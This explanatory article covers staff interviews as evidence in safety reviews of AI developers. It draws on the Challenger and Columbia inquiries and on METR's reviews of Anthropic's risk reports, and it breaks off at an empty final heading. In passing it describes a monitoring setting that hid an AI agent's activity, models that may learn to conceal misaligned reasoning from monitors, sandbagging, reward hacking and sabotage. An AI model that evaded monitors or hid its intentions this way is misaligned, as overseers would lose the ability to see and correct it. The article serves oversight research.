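# Interviewing AI developer staff as evidence in safety reviews

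## What staff interviews add to a safety review

A safety review of an artificial intelligence (AI) company is an examination of its safety claims and practices by people who did not write them. The reviewer may be a private firm, a non-profit organisation or a public body, and can draw evidence from the company's documents, tests of its models and internal systems, and conversations with the people who build, test and release those models. Outside reviewers of AI have so far relied mostly on tests. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper on placing outside reviewers inside AI companies, says that most third-party evaluations have probed a model through an external interface before its release. Accident investigators and nuclear inspectors have been questioning staff for much longer.

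The companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, are called developers. An outsider can use a developer's products but cannot see which other models it runs internally or how it decided that a product was ready. Published test results only partly fill this gap. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of developers, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that public information rarely has enough detail to show the exact conditions of a test, or whether someone softened or withheld a bad result. Legislators have started to require outside checks. Charnock and colleagues report that a 2026 Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with its safety provisions.

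Much of what a reviewer examines is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A developer might argue that its new model gives a novice no real help in making a biological weapon because the model failed demanding tests, filters block requests on the subject, and staff watch for attempts to get round the filters. A good deal of the evidence for such an argument concerns what people do, including how hard the testers tried, who read the results, and how the staff watching the filters respond to an alarm. Interviews bear most directly on the steps that rest on this kind of evidence.

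Interviews have a place in compliance reviews, adequacy reviews and audits. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) discuss reviews of whether a developer follows its own safety framework, which is its policy for managing catastrophic risks. They distinguish these from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework would keep the risks down if everyone followed it, and they reserve the word "audit" for more formal and standardised work. Brundage and colleagues use "audit" more broadly, for any rigorous outside check of safety claims and practices that involves deep access to non-public information.

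### Four classes of information

Homewood and colleagues sort a reviewer's possible sources into four classes. Structural information concerns how a company intends to govern safety, and includes organisation charts, board minutes and public statements. Procedural information concerns how the company turns those intentions into processes, and includes process documents, internal reports and approval emails. Operational information comes from daily work, through task walkthroughs, message threads, meetings the reviewer attends and casual conversations. Technical information comes from the models and the systems around them, and includes evaluation results, system logs and monitoring tools.

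Staff interviews belong to the operational class, but Homewood and colleagues count an interview with a senior executive as structural and one with the person who leads a process as procedural. The difference matters when a developer reports that a reviewer "interviewed staff". An executive can explain who has the authority to stop a release, and the owner of the release process can explain the checklist, but they may not know what the engineer on duty did with the checklist before the last launch. A reviewer who interviews only executives and process owners learns how the company intends to work, but may not learn what happens in practice.

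Interviews are also among the less sensitive ways of seeing daily practice. Homewood and colleagues rate the confidentiality of every kind of interview as medium, and that of walkthroughs, operational messages and nearly all technical sources as high. Their minimal review uses only structural sources, the middle version adds procedural sources and staff interviews, and the comprehensive version adds the remaining operational sources and the technical ones. So a developer unwilling to show reviewers its code or message threads can still let them interview its engineers.

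Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, apply the same four classes to audits by a company's own audit department for its board. They go further by calling operational evidence the only way to detect when real behaviour diverges from documented processes. That is a little too strong, since a system log can also reveal a skipped step. But a log covers only what someone decided to log, and it seldom shows why the step was skipped.

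Staff cannot report what they have not noticed. In 2026, an evaluator from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found that changing one setting completely hid an AI agent's activity. Charnock and colleagues describe the weaknesses found in this exercise as previously unknown, so interviews would not have revealed them. In the same paper, they conclude that most reviews will need to combine access to systems, people and documents.

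### What documents tend to omit

Someone writing a release report wants to support a decision and has little reason to include doubts that did not change it. Charnock and colleagues add that staff who build and operate safety systems know things about them that they may never have written down. The omissions that matter most to a reviewer are undocumented concerns, informal practices and disagreements. In a hypothetical example, a developer has just launched a new model, and the launch file contains a capabilities report, a completed checklist and the minutes of the committee that gave approval.

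The capabilities report gives the model a low score on a test of whether it can help with biological weapons. The engineer who ran the test remembers that the software linking the model to its search tools crashed in about a fifth of the attempts, and she suspects that a stable set-up would have raised the score. She told nobody, because the deadline had passed and the score was well below the company's limit, so her concern went undocumented. Employees may tell an outside reviewer about problems they have kept from senior management. Homewood and colleagues, drawing on research into audits in other industries, list this as a benefit of outside review, while Charnock and colleagues describe it as a difficulty for developers, who have less control over what a reviewer learns in conversation. Both are right, and the evidence is valuable in large part because the developer has less control over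 it. But the evidence depends on the engineer's willingness to speak, and self-censorship is common.

Staff interviews can reveal informal practices that a developer's records don't show. Suppose a checklist requires two people to read every conversation that an automatic filter flagged during trial use, and two people sign the form. In the last week before a launch, however, the team usually splits the conversations, and each person also signs for the half that only the other has read. Nobody on the team regards this as cheating, and they have worked this way since the number of flagged conversations tripled. The paperwork still looks perfect. Informal practices can also add safeguards. If a third colleague rereads the most serious conversations at home, out of conscience, the developer has a safeguard that no safety case mentions, and will lose it without noticing when he changes jobs.

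The minutes say only that the committee approved the release. Two of its five members had wanted to wait a fortnight and repeat the biological test with better tools. They lost the argument, accepted the outcome and saw no point in writing a dissent. A reviewer who hears about this disagreement learns which part of the safety case looked weakest to the people who knew it best, and can combine that with the engineer's story about the crashes, which the two members may never have heard. Brundage and colleagues cite research on groupthink, the tendency of close-knit teams to suppress their doubts and explain away warnings, as one reason to bring in outsiders. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from more than 100 researchers and practitioners, urges developers to let reviewers report where their conclusions differ from those of employees.

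The interviews give the reviewer a short list of things to check that the file alone would not have supplied. None of the three omissions proves that the model is dangerous. The crashes may not have affected the score, and the committee's majority may have been right to go ahead.

### Four kinds of testimony

Testimony is what a person tells a reviewer, aloud or in writing, about what they saw, did or thought. The test engineer in the invented release might mention within a minute that she ran the biological test on a Tuesday, that her team always repeats a crashed run, that she considers the model safe enough to launch, and that the security team was unhappy about the date. Each statement needs to be treated differently, and a reviewer who records them all as "staff confirmed" loses most of the information.

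When a staff member describes something she did at a particular time with a particular version of the model, the reviewer can compare her account with logs and with the memory of anyone else who was there. The more detail she gives, the easier her account is to check. She may still misremember, or may have seen only part of what happened.

Some staff statements describe usual practice, such as "We always repeat a crashed run." Charnock and colleagues report that an Anthropic employee told METR that strengthening training environments was the "[m]ain way we've defended against reward hacks". A reward hack is a trick by which a model earns a high score in training without doing the task properly. Statements about usual practice sum up many occasions, so a reviewer can neither confirm nor refute them with one log entry. People also tend to describe a procedure as it should work, or as it worked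 when things went well. It is better for the reviewer to ask what happened the last few times, and to put the same question to several people who do the same job.

Her view that the model is safe enough is a belief about risk. Charnock and colleagues propose that reviewers collect such beliefs by asking technical staff whether current alignment techniques, the methods developers use to make models behave as intended, will still be reliable in three, six and twelve months. Reviewers would also ask whether replacements will be ready where staff expect gaps. No document can verify the answers at the time, though a later reviewer can compare them with what happened. Until then, their value depends on what the person knows and the reasons they give. A confident "yes" adds little to a safety case that the same person helped to write. But if several well-placed engineers expect a technique to fail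 within six months and the safety case assumes it will hold, the reviewer has found a disagreement that the developer should explain.

What an interviewee outside the security team says about that team is hearsay. The reviewer should treat it as a lead and check it with the security team. Five people who repeat the same rumour should count as one source. However, the spread of a rumour is itself a finding if it affects how people work. For example, if half the engineers have heard that managers will not tolerate another delay, they may work differently whether or not the rumour is true.

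### Interview access at four levels of assurance

How much of this a reviewer can collect depends on whom the developer lets them meet. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which express how much confidence an audit can justify. The range of interviews widens at each level, and the levels also differ in many other ways, including duration and access to the models.

| AI Assurance Level | Interview access | When Brundage and colleagues expected it to be feasible (January 2026) |
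|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Key staff, on governance structure and reporting lines | Already |
| 2, moderate | Staff across safety, security, policy and product | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | All relevant personnel | Uncertain; possibly early 2027, with significant investment soon |
| 4, very high | Staff interviews at short notice | Uncertain; possibly late 2027, on the same condition |

Level 1 audits are similar to the external evaluations developers already commission (Fortune, 2026). Interviews at this level yield mostly what Homewood and colleagues call structural information, because the auditor asks who is responsible for what. Brundage and colleagues think a level 1 audit cannot detect gaps between documentation and actual practice. It would also miss dangerous abilities that only skilled testers can draw out of a model, undisclosed systems or training runs, and deliberate concealment.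 The auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. In the invented release, a level 1 auditor would learn that a committee approves launches but would probably never meet the engineer.

At level 2, the auditor talks to staff in four functions to learn how they make decisions in practice, rather than what policy says. Brundage and colleagues expect this to expose sloppiness and departures from stated policy in the areas the auditor examines. They do not expect it to detect problems in systems or processes outside the sample, long-running concealment, undisclosed training runs or sophisticated fraud. An auditor at this level has to assume that the sample is representative and that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. The first assumption is hard to meet in interviews, because informal practices can vary from team to team. Level 3 removes the limit on whom the auditor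 may question. Level 4 gives staff and managers less time to prepare a common account.

The forecast for level 2 was partly borne out in 2026, when several reviews met some of the level's requirements but not all. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, but it was a pilot that covered only the risk from misaligned AI agents inside the companies, and its assessment window was one month. Level 2 calls for months on site, but the two on-site reviews that Charnock and colleagues describe lasted three weeks at Anthropic, with one evaluator, and six days at OpenAI. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published on 16 November, describes a project closer to the required length, in which six Apollo researchers are to work inside OpenAI for four months. They will study whether models try to subvert the controls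 on them, a much narrower subject than how the company makes its decisions.

Access also remains in dispute. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot programme appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz praises OpenAI for its choice of four assessors and for inviting them voluntarily, but he also holds that the arrangement does not meet Altman's commitment.

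Brundage and colleagues predicted only when a level 2 audit would become feasible, so a company's reluctance to commission one does not prove them wrong. The 2026 reviews do not confirm the prediction, because none attempted interviews across all four functions over several months. The date for level 3 looks harder to meet. Six companies have told the White House that they will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, but the pledge is voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). An auditor who starts in January would have to obtain, within a few months, the authority to examine any part of the company and question anyone relevant, which no developer has yet granted to an outsider.

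## What engineers told accident inquiries that the documents had not shown

Investigators of two accidents involving the space shuttle, NASA's reusable spacecraft, published enough evidence for readers to compare engineers' accounts with what was already on paper. Challenger broke apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, and Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003. Each accident killed all seven people on board. Before each one, engineers had worried about the fault that caused it.

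### Challenger: what was already on paper

Morton Thiokol built the space shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters in segments, with a pair of rubber O-rings to seal each joint against hot gas, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed the work. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) contains a long paper trail about these seals. Since December 1982, NASA had listed the joint as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the vehicle. In mid-1985, after finding that a primary ring had failed to seal on an earlier flight, Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, placed a formal launch constraint on later flights and then waived it each time. Thiokol had also tested whether a squeezed O-ring stayed in contact with the metal as a joint opened. It did at 100°F, but at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at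 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes.

On 31 July 1985, Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, wrote to the company's vice-president of engineering, Robert Lund, warning that a joint failure would be "a catastrophe of the highest order", with loss of life. Letters of Note's *The result would be a catastrophe* (2009) reproduces the distribution list, which names four other people at Thiokol and nobody from NASA. In October Boisjoly's colleague Robert Ebeling began a report to Allan McDonald, who ran the rocket motor project, with the word "HELP!"

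Hardly any of this reached the people who approved the launch. The Rogers Commission found no mention of the O-ring problem in several inches of readiness paperwork for the flight. Thiokol had asked to close the problem, and five days before the launch, Marshall staff mistakenly marked it as closed in their tracking system. When a commissioner asked Thiokol's Brian Russell why he had proposed closing a problem that a task force was still trying to solve, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it."

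A reviewer with only the readiness file would have seen no open problem with the boosters. Thiokol's internal memos would have shown that engineers feared the joint could fail, though the passages the commission quotes from Boisjoly's memo are about erosion and do not mention cold.

### The teleconference of 27 January

On the afternoon before the launch, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature in Florida would fall far below freezing overnight. They alerted McDonald, who was at the launch site, and he asked for a teleconference. At 8:45 that evening more than 30 people joined the main call from Utah, Florida and Marshall's base in Alabama.

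The engineers faxed charts of the damage on earlier flights, and Lund presented their conclusion that NASA should not launch with the O-rings colder than 53°F, the lowest temperature on any previous flight. Boisjoly admitted that he could not quantify his concern. Far more soot had got past a seal on the flight at 53°F than on any other, but somebody pointed out that a seal had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. Mulloy rejected the engineers' reasoning. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said the recommendation appalled him, but that he would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Joe Kilminster, who headed Thiokol's booster programme, then asked for five minutes off the call.

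The break lasted about half an hour. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, argued their case again with sketches and photographs, and stopped when they saw they were not getting through. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, agreed to recommend a launch without polling the engineers. Kilminster read out the new rationale when the call resumed. A NASA manager asked whether anybody disagreed, and nobody spoke.

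Later that night Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, about the booster recovery ships. Mulloy did not mention the argument with Thiokol, because he considered it resolved and a matter to be handled at his own level. Aldrich, the launch director and two other senior officials testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections.

The records of that evening's call were the engineers' charts, some private notes, and a fax signed by Kilminster that recommended launch. Mulloy told the Rogers Commission that NASA did not record such calls. A reader of the charts and the fax could have learned that Thiokol had changed its advice, but not why, or that the engineers still objected.

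### How the commission reconstructed the evening

The commission learned about the call from McDonald, who spoke up without being asked. KPBS (2021) recounts that he was sitting at the back of a closed hearing on 10 February when a NASA official glossed over Thiokol's opposition to the launch. He raised his hand and told the commissioners about it. Four days later, the commission assembled the call's participants at Kennedy Space Center. The chairman, William Rogers, began by saying that nobody needed to take an oath, then changed his mind and swore in nine people from Thiokol. He also asked for everyone's private notes, because the participants might disagree about what people had said. McDonald's handwritten notes are now in the Rogers Commission's published record.

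Some of the documents also came from witnesses. According to the engineering news site GlobalSpec, Boisjoly said that Thiokol's managers and lawyers had advised the engineers to answer only yes or no. On 19 February, in a closed interview, he handed over his memos and activity reports. Interviews can therefore produce documents that the witness knows about and the reviewer does not.

In the weeks that followed, the Rogers Commission compared the witnesses' accounts. They mostly agreed about the sequence of events but often disagreed about what people had meant. After a shorter call earlier that evening, one Marshall manager believed that Thiokol was recommending a delay, but his superior, who was on the same call, had heard only questions. Mason said that NASA's reaction made little difference to him, but Lund said that Thiokol had always had to show that its boosters were ready, and that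 night "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Boisjoly described the same reversal. In The Public's Radio's *40 years after Challenger lingering guilt and lessons learned*, Russell still called it an impossible burden of proof. Lund recognised the change only several days afterwards, so no document from that night could have contained his explanation.

Testimony could also be wrong. Mulloy assured the commission that the O-ring concern appeared in the readiness record through the last review before launch. The commissioners checked the record for Challenger's flight and found no mention of it.

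### Feynman's comparison of failure estimates

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, suspected that the trouble went beyond one joint. He collected estimates of the chance of losing the vehicle and its crew on a flight. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the commission's report, gives a range from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The working engineers gave the high figures and management the very low ones. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

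Feynman drew on interviews with managers and engineers, many of them informal, and on the history of solid-fuel rockets, which had failed 121 times in nearly 2,900 flights. His figures for the shuttle's main engines suggest that managers were not the only ones who underestimated the risk. Marshall's engineers put the chance of an engine failure at 1 in 300, and an independent engineer who consulted for NASA put it at 1 or 2 in 100. But engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, put it at 1 in 10,000, so a reviewer who interviewed only them would have been far too reassured.

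Feynman talked to engineers who had just seen a shuttle destroyed, whereas the NASA document he quotes defending the low figure dates from February 1985. This weakens the comparison, because some of the engineers may have been gloomier than they would have been a year earlier. Later flights still supported their estimates. The second shuttle loss, Columbia's, came on the 113th flight. Two losses in that many flights would be unsurprising if the risk were 1 in 100 per flight, but if it were 1 in 100,000, the chance of two or more would be less than one in a million.

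### Columbia: a concern in writing that went nowhere

About 82 seconds after Columbia's launch on 16 January 2003, a large piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and struck the left wing. Engineers who reviewed the launch films noticed the strike the next day, but no camera had a clear view of it. They wanted images of the wing in orbit, which the US military could supply. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) counts three separate requests for images and at least eight missed opportunities to discover the damage.

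Much of this was written down at the time. The film reviewers emailed a report and video clips to colleagues across NASA and its contractors, and duty managers logged entries about the strike. Rodney Rocha, NASA's chief engineer for the shuttle's heat protection, asked by email whether the crew had instructions to inspect the wing. He got no answer, according to *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*. In another message he wrote, "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?" After managers refused to seek images, he drafted a stronger protest but never sent it. He later explained that he had not wanted to bypass the chain of command.

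Rocha (2011), in *Accident Case Study of Organizational Silence & Communication Breakdown*, writes that programme managers shut down every request. Wald and Schwartz (2003), in *Shuttle Inquiry Uncovers Flaws in Communication*, report that the leader of the mission management team did not know about the three requests for satellite images. The accounts do not fully agree, partly because the requests took different paths and the engineers never filed a "chit", a formal request that, in Rocha's view, might have forced an official reply.

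The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also looked at why the engineers' concern went no further. Under NASA's own procedures, the engineers studying the strike should have become a "Tiger Team", with a defined role and managers responsible for it. NASA never gave them that status, which left them in what the board called "organizational limbo". The day after the launch, before any analysis had started, senior managers made it known that they did not consider the strike a safety problem. Foam had come off on many flights, and NASA was under heavy pressure to finish a section of the International Space Station by February 2004. The board found that Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, asked about the foam mainly because it might affect the next launch.

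The engineers also needed images to judge how bad the damage was, but without evidence of damage they could not persuade managers to get images. Instead, they applied a computer model to a piece of debris they estimated at 1,200 cubic inches, though Boeing had checked the model only against debris of up to 3 cubic inches. Rocha concedes that managers received weak evidence.

Interviews therefore added fewer new facts after Columbia than they had after Challenger. NASA had to release many of the emails under freedom of information law before the board published its report. The board promised many of its witnesses confidentiality, and its interviews mostly explained the emails and the gaps between them. Workers said their colleagues were praised for every day they saved and found it hard to admit that a date was impossible. One said of the schedule that "even though you don't want it to affect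 decision-making, it probably does".

A reviewer with access to the engineers' mailboxes during the flight could have found the concern without interviewing anybody.

### How a concern fails to reach the record

Many concerns are spoken but never written down. In late 1985, Ebeling told fellow members of the seal task force that Thiokol should stop shipping motors until it had fixed the joint. When the Rogers Commission asked whether he had voiced this, he answered, "Unfortunately, not to the right people." The minutes of a higher committee could not have recorded a concern he had raised only with his peers. An interviewer can ask what worries colleagues have mentioned to each other, and then who else heard them.

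Other concerns are reported but lose detail as they are passed up to senior managers. On 8 February 1985 Thiokol gave Marshall its most detailed analysis of O-ring damage so far, and for the first time named low temperature as a factor. Thirteen days later, at NASA's top-level readiness review, this had been reduced to one reference to the damage as "acceptable", with no mention of temperature. Detail was also lost by word of mouth on the morning of Challenger's launch, when Marshall's director, William Lucas, heard that some people at Thiokol had raised a concern about the weather and that everyone had since agreed there was no problem. A reviewer can look for such omissions by showing the final summary to the person who did the original analysis and asking what is missing.

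Managers can also keep a concern out of the record by classifying it as something else. Aldrich told the commission that the booster project had not counted O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so nobody logged it in the system that would have brought it to his office. NASA came to treat foam strikes as a maintenance matter. In October 2002, three months before Columbia's last launch, a large piece of foam came off the same part of the tank that would shed foam on that launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that managers rejected a recommendation to class this as an in-flight anomaly, which would have obliged NASA to resolve it before the next launch. They assigned it as an "action" instead, and the deadline slipped until after Columbia was due to return. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls such gradual acceptance "the normalization of deviance", and *Critical Issues in the History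 of Spaceflight* applies the term to both accidents. People who have accepted a problem will not volunteer it as a concern, so a reviewer may do better to ask what used to alarm them and no longer does.

Finally, people hold back objections. Rocha never sent his last protest, and none of the Thiokol engineers spoke when NASA asked at the end of the call whether anyone disagreed. Boisjoly said afterwards that he had had his say and respected management's right to decide. He still disagreed, but the NASA managers on the line had no way to know that.

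### Would the warnings have stood out beforehand?

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable than it was, once one knows that it happened. Anyone who reads Boisjoly's memo today knows that Challenger was lost, but a reviewer in January 1986 would have found the memo among many other worries about the shuttle.

Rockwell raised one of those worries on the morning of the launch. It had built the orbiter, the winged part of the shuttle that carried the crew, and feared that ice on the launch tower might damage it. Its representatives told NASA that they could not assure a safe flight because nobody had launched in such conditions before. Thiokol's engineers had made much the same argument about the cold. NASA's own engineers calculated that the ice would miss the orbiter, and Aldrich went ahead. The Rogers Commission called the decision questionable but found that the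 ice had not caused the accident. Before the launch, a reviewer could not have told from the form of the two warnings which one mattered.

Lucas and the launch director both testified that they would have objected to the launch, or stopped it, had they known what Thiokol's engineers thought. The commission believed that a launch would then have been highly unlikely. The officials may have been sincere, but there is some reason to doubt their testimony. They were speaking after seven deaths, and Aldrich had heard a contractor's doubts on the morning of the launch and gone ahead anyway.

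Selection effects are a separate difficulty, because inquiries study flights that ended in disaster and so collect the warnings that came true. Learning how often such warnings are right would also require counting the objections engineers raised before safe flights, which accident investigators have little reason to collect. The Columbia board did count the earlier foam losses. It identified six from the same part of the tank, two of which NASA had not noticed at the time, and all six flights landed safely. Those landings gave managers some reason to feel reassured, but less than they thought. If one such loss in four had been fatal, six safe landings in a row would still have occurred about 18% of the time.

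The Columbia Accident Investigation Board itself nearly mistook a selection effect for a real pattern. Five of the seven known foam losses from this part of the tank, including the fatal one, had happened on Columbia's flights, and the board was at first inclined to blame NASA for missing the pattern. It then found that cameras had captured this part of the tank on 26 of Columbia's 28 missions but on only 14 of Discovery's 30, so Columbia probably stood out because NASA had more pictures from its flights.

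The best reply to these objections is that a reviewer does not need to know which warning will come true. Thiokol's engineers had opposed the launch, and the people who approved it did not know. That would have been a serious finding even if Challenger had landed safely, and a reviewer could have established it by asking the engineers what they had recommended and the launch director what he had heard. A false alarm is also much less disruptive for a reviewer than for a launch team, because the reviewer only has to look into it.

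On the night of the teleconference, the managers considered temperature only for the flights with O-ring damage, and saw no pattern. When the Rogers Commission later included the undamaged flights, it found that O-rings had suffered heat damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300. The commission chose its dividing line after seeing the data, which makes the result look somewhat stronger than it is. But the figures were available before the launch, and Boisjoly's worry was reason enough to look at them.

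Reviewers can also examine parts that have not failed. Challenger's main engines worked perfectly on its last flight, so Feynman investigated them to see whether the weaknesses in the booster programme were more general. He found the same slow relaxation of standards. Under the original rule, engineers could approve a part for a given running time only if two samples had lasted twice as long without failing. NASA eventually set the limit for one set of turbine blades at 1,375 seconds, even though inspectors had already found a crack at that running time. Feynman knew that a shuttle had been lost, so he did not escape hindsight entirely, but he had no engine failure to guide him. A reviewer on a routine visit would start from much the same position.

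## Staff interviews and surveys in reviews of AI developers

The Rogers Commission questioned Thiokol's engineers under oath after a disaster. A reviewer of an AI developer usually starts work before anything has gone badly wrong, and talks to staff only with the company's permission. METR reviewed Anthropic on those terms between October 2025 and November 2026, completing one structured interview in the earliest review and about fifteen in the latest.

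### The assurance checklist and the one interview

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic wrote a report on sabotage by its own models, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that contribute to a later catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* describes the work as practice for duties the company might later have under its safety framework. Anthropic concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 was very low but not negligible, and asked METR to comment publicly on the argument. METR received a draft on 20 August, and its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) followed on 28 October.

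Near the start, METR sent Anthropic an assurance checklist, a list of assumptions it expected its assessment to depend on. Anthropic had to state whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain its answer. METR had used a similar list with OpenAI for GPT-5. Most items concerned facts that an outsider can't easily establish by testing a model. For example, METR wanted confirmation that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would quietly weaken a dangerous ability, and that nobody had seen it deliberately underperform in tests at any point in training. A catch-all item covered anything else researchers would consider essential for judging the upper limit of the model's dangerous abilities. METR published the list but could not publish Anthropic's answers.

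METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the completed checklist. If the company has confirmed that there are no unreported problems, an engineer who knows of one then has a specific false statement to object to. After seeing the answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them, to check for misrepresentation. People who have read their employer's version may repeat it. But circulating the answers more widely leaves fewer employees who have not read them, so it would make sense to hold the interviews first and open the document to staff afterwards.

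Anthropic posted an open call on its internal Slack for volunteers who knew the subject. It allowed METR to privately contact both volunteers and other employees to arrange one-to-one interviews. Being able to approach other employees was valuable because people who volunteer may differ from those who don't. But by the time METR finished its review, it had been able to interview only one employee. METR noticed no substantial inconsistency between the checklist and what this person believed to be true.

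A single interview is weak evidence. Suppose one in five of the knowledgeable staff knew of a particular error in the checklist. If interviewees were picked at random from all the knowledgeable staff and were willing to talk, one interview would miss the error 80% of the time, while fifteen would all miss it only about 3.5% of the time. METR also held calls with Anthropic staff during the review, but the staff were answering questions METR had put to the company, so the calls did not independently check the company's answers.

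### How Anthropic corrected its answer on training pressure

Claude Opus 4 can write out its reasoning before it acts, and people or other programs can read that reasoning for signs of bad intentions. A known weakness of this method is that if a developer penalises a model in training for writing down such intentions, the model may learn to leave them out and still act on them. In its checklist answers, Anthropic described the training pressure on the model's written reasoning as negligible.

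METR asked for details. Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. It later published information on the subject in the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5 (the document a developer issues about a new model's abilities and risks). The correction mattered to METR's assessment because one of the three significant issues in its final review was that Opus 4 might have learned to hide misaligned goals without putting them into words, especially under pressure of this kind. METR still judged the risk of sabotage to be low, partly because the model's abilities were limited.

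This correction came from a further check Anthropic made after METR's follow-up questions, not from the structured interview. METR doesn't report whether it asked its one interviewee about training pressure, and asking might not have helped. The original answer looks like an honest mistake, and an employee who shared it would have agreed with the checklist. Such interviews can expose a statement that staff know to be false. When staff are mistaken too, someone has to check the training records, and a reviewer can prompt that by asking how the company knows its statement is true.

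METR's other follow-up questions had mixed results. Anthropic supplied evidence about the accuracy of its monitors and about a "deceptive AI" persona in early versions of the model. It also explained how it had estimated the growth in computing power between models, but METR could not directly verify the estimates. When METR asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it, Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policies covered the report and that it had received no reports of noncompliance related to sabotage risks. That reply covers only concerns that reached the official channel, so it would miss one like Rodney Rocha's unsent protest about Columbia.

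### The survey of 16 staff

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report also covered the risk that a model might automate research and development, in AI or other fields. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 because the model could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Most of Anthropic's tests of this ability were no longer informative because models had come close to the maximum score. It therefore relied primarily on an internal survey of 16 staff, as METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains.

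The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding, the software that lets a model carry out long tasks. Eleven respondents chose the lowest answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". The other five gave answers that implied a higher risk, and Anthropic then sent each of them a direct message.

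Anthropic wrote in its risk report that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It explained that the five had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But Anthropic told METR privately that one of the five had never directly answered the question. It thought this person "was clearly answering something different". METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". An accurate summary would have been that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not directly answer.

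METR rated the survey's lowest option as a significant issue because a researcher who put the chance at 1% and another who put it at 45% would both have chosen it. Fifteen such answers can't support a claim that the risk is very low, since any of them could mean a chance of 45%. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%", or letting respondents enter any percentage.

The survey's framing was also leading. Its title mentioned ASL-4, a level in Anthropic's safety framework that brings stricter safeguards, and its opening line described the answers as a main input to the decision on that level. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR rated the framing as a minor problem. It didn't object to telling staff the survey's purpose, but thought the wording might nudge them to understate what the model could do.

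METR also rated the selective follow-up as minor. Employees may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. METR had no reason to think this pressure was strong in this case, though it saw only Anthropic's summaries of the exchanges.

This objection deserves more weight than METR gave it, even if nobody felt any pressure. Anthropic partly attributed the worrying answers to people misreading the threshold. Some of the eleven who chose the lowest answer may have misread it too, perhaps by imagining a harder test than the one intended. But Anthropic followed up only the worrying answers, so it could correct only the misunderstandings that made the model look too capable. The procedure turned five dissenting answers into none in the published summary. Anthropic could have avoided this bias by sending all 16 respondents the same clarification and asking them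 to answer again.

Another minor objection was that the sample was small. Even if the 16 respondents had been a random sample of the research staff, five dissenting answers would be consistent with about 14% to 56% of all researchers initially sharing that view. A bigger survey would narrow this range, but it would not help much if the respondents had barely used the model. METR also wanted Anthropic to describe what access respondents had and for how long.

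METR's last significant objection to the survey was about calibration, or how well people's stated probabilities match what happens. Based on its own experiments, METR doubted that staff can judge how AI affects their work. It was especially sceptical that they could estimate how much more someone could get out of a model they had not used for long.

Anthropic's argument would have had a gap even if the survey on this question had been flawless. METR pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research while humans still chose the direction of that research, and that this acceleration could bring many of the same dangers as full automation.

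METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. Based only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report, it would probably have disagreed. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6, and because the model had been in public use for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. In a March 2026 review of Anthropic's sabotage report on the same model, METR had also drawn confidence from several weeks of public use without major incidents. A company deciding whether to release a model doesn't yet have evidence from public use, and for this risk Anthropic relied mainly on the survey.

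### Company statements in the Frontier Risk Report

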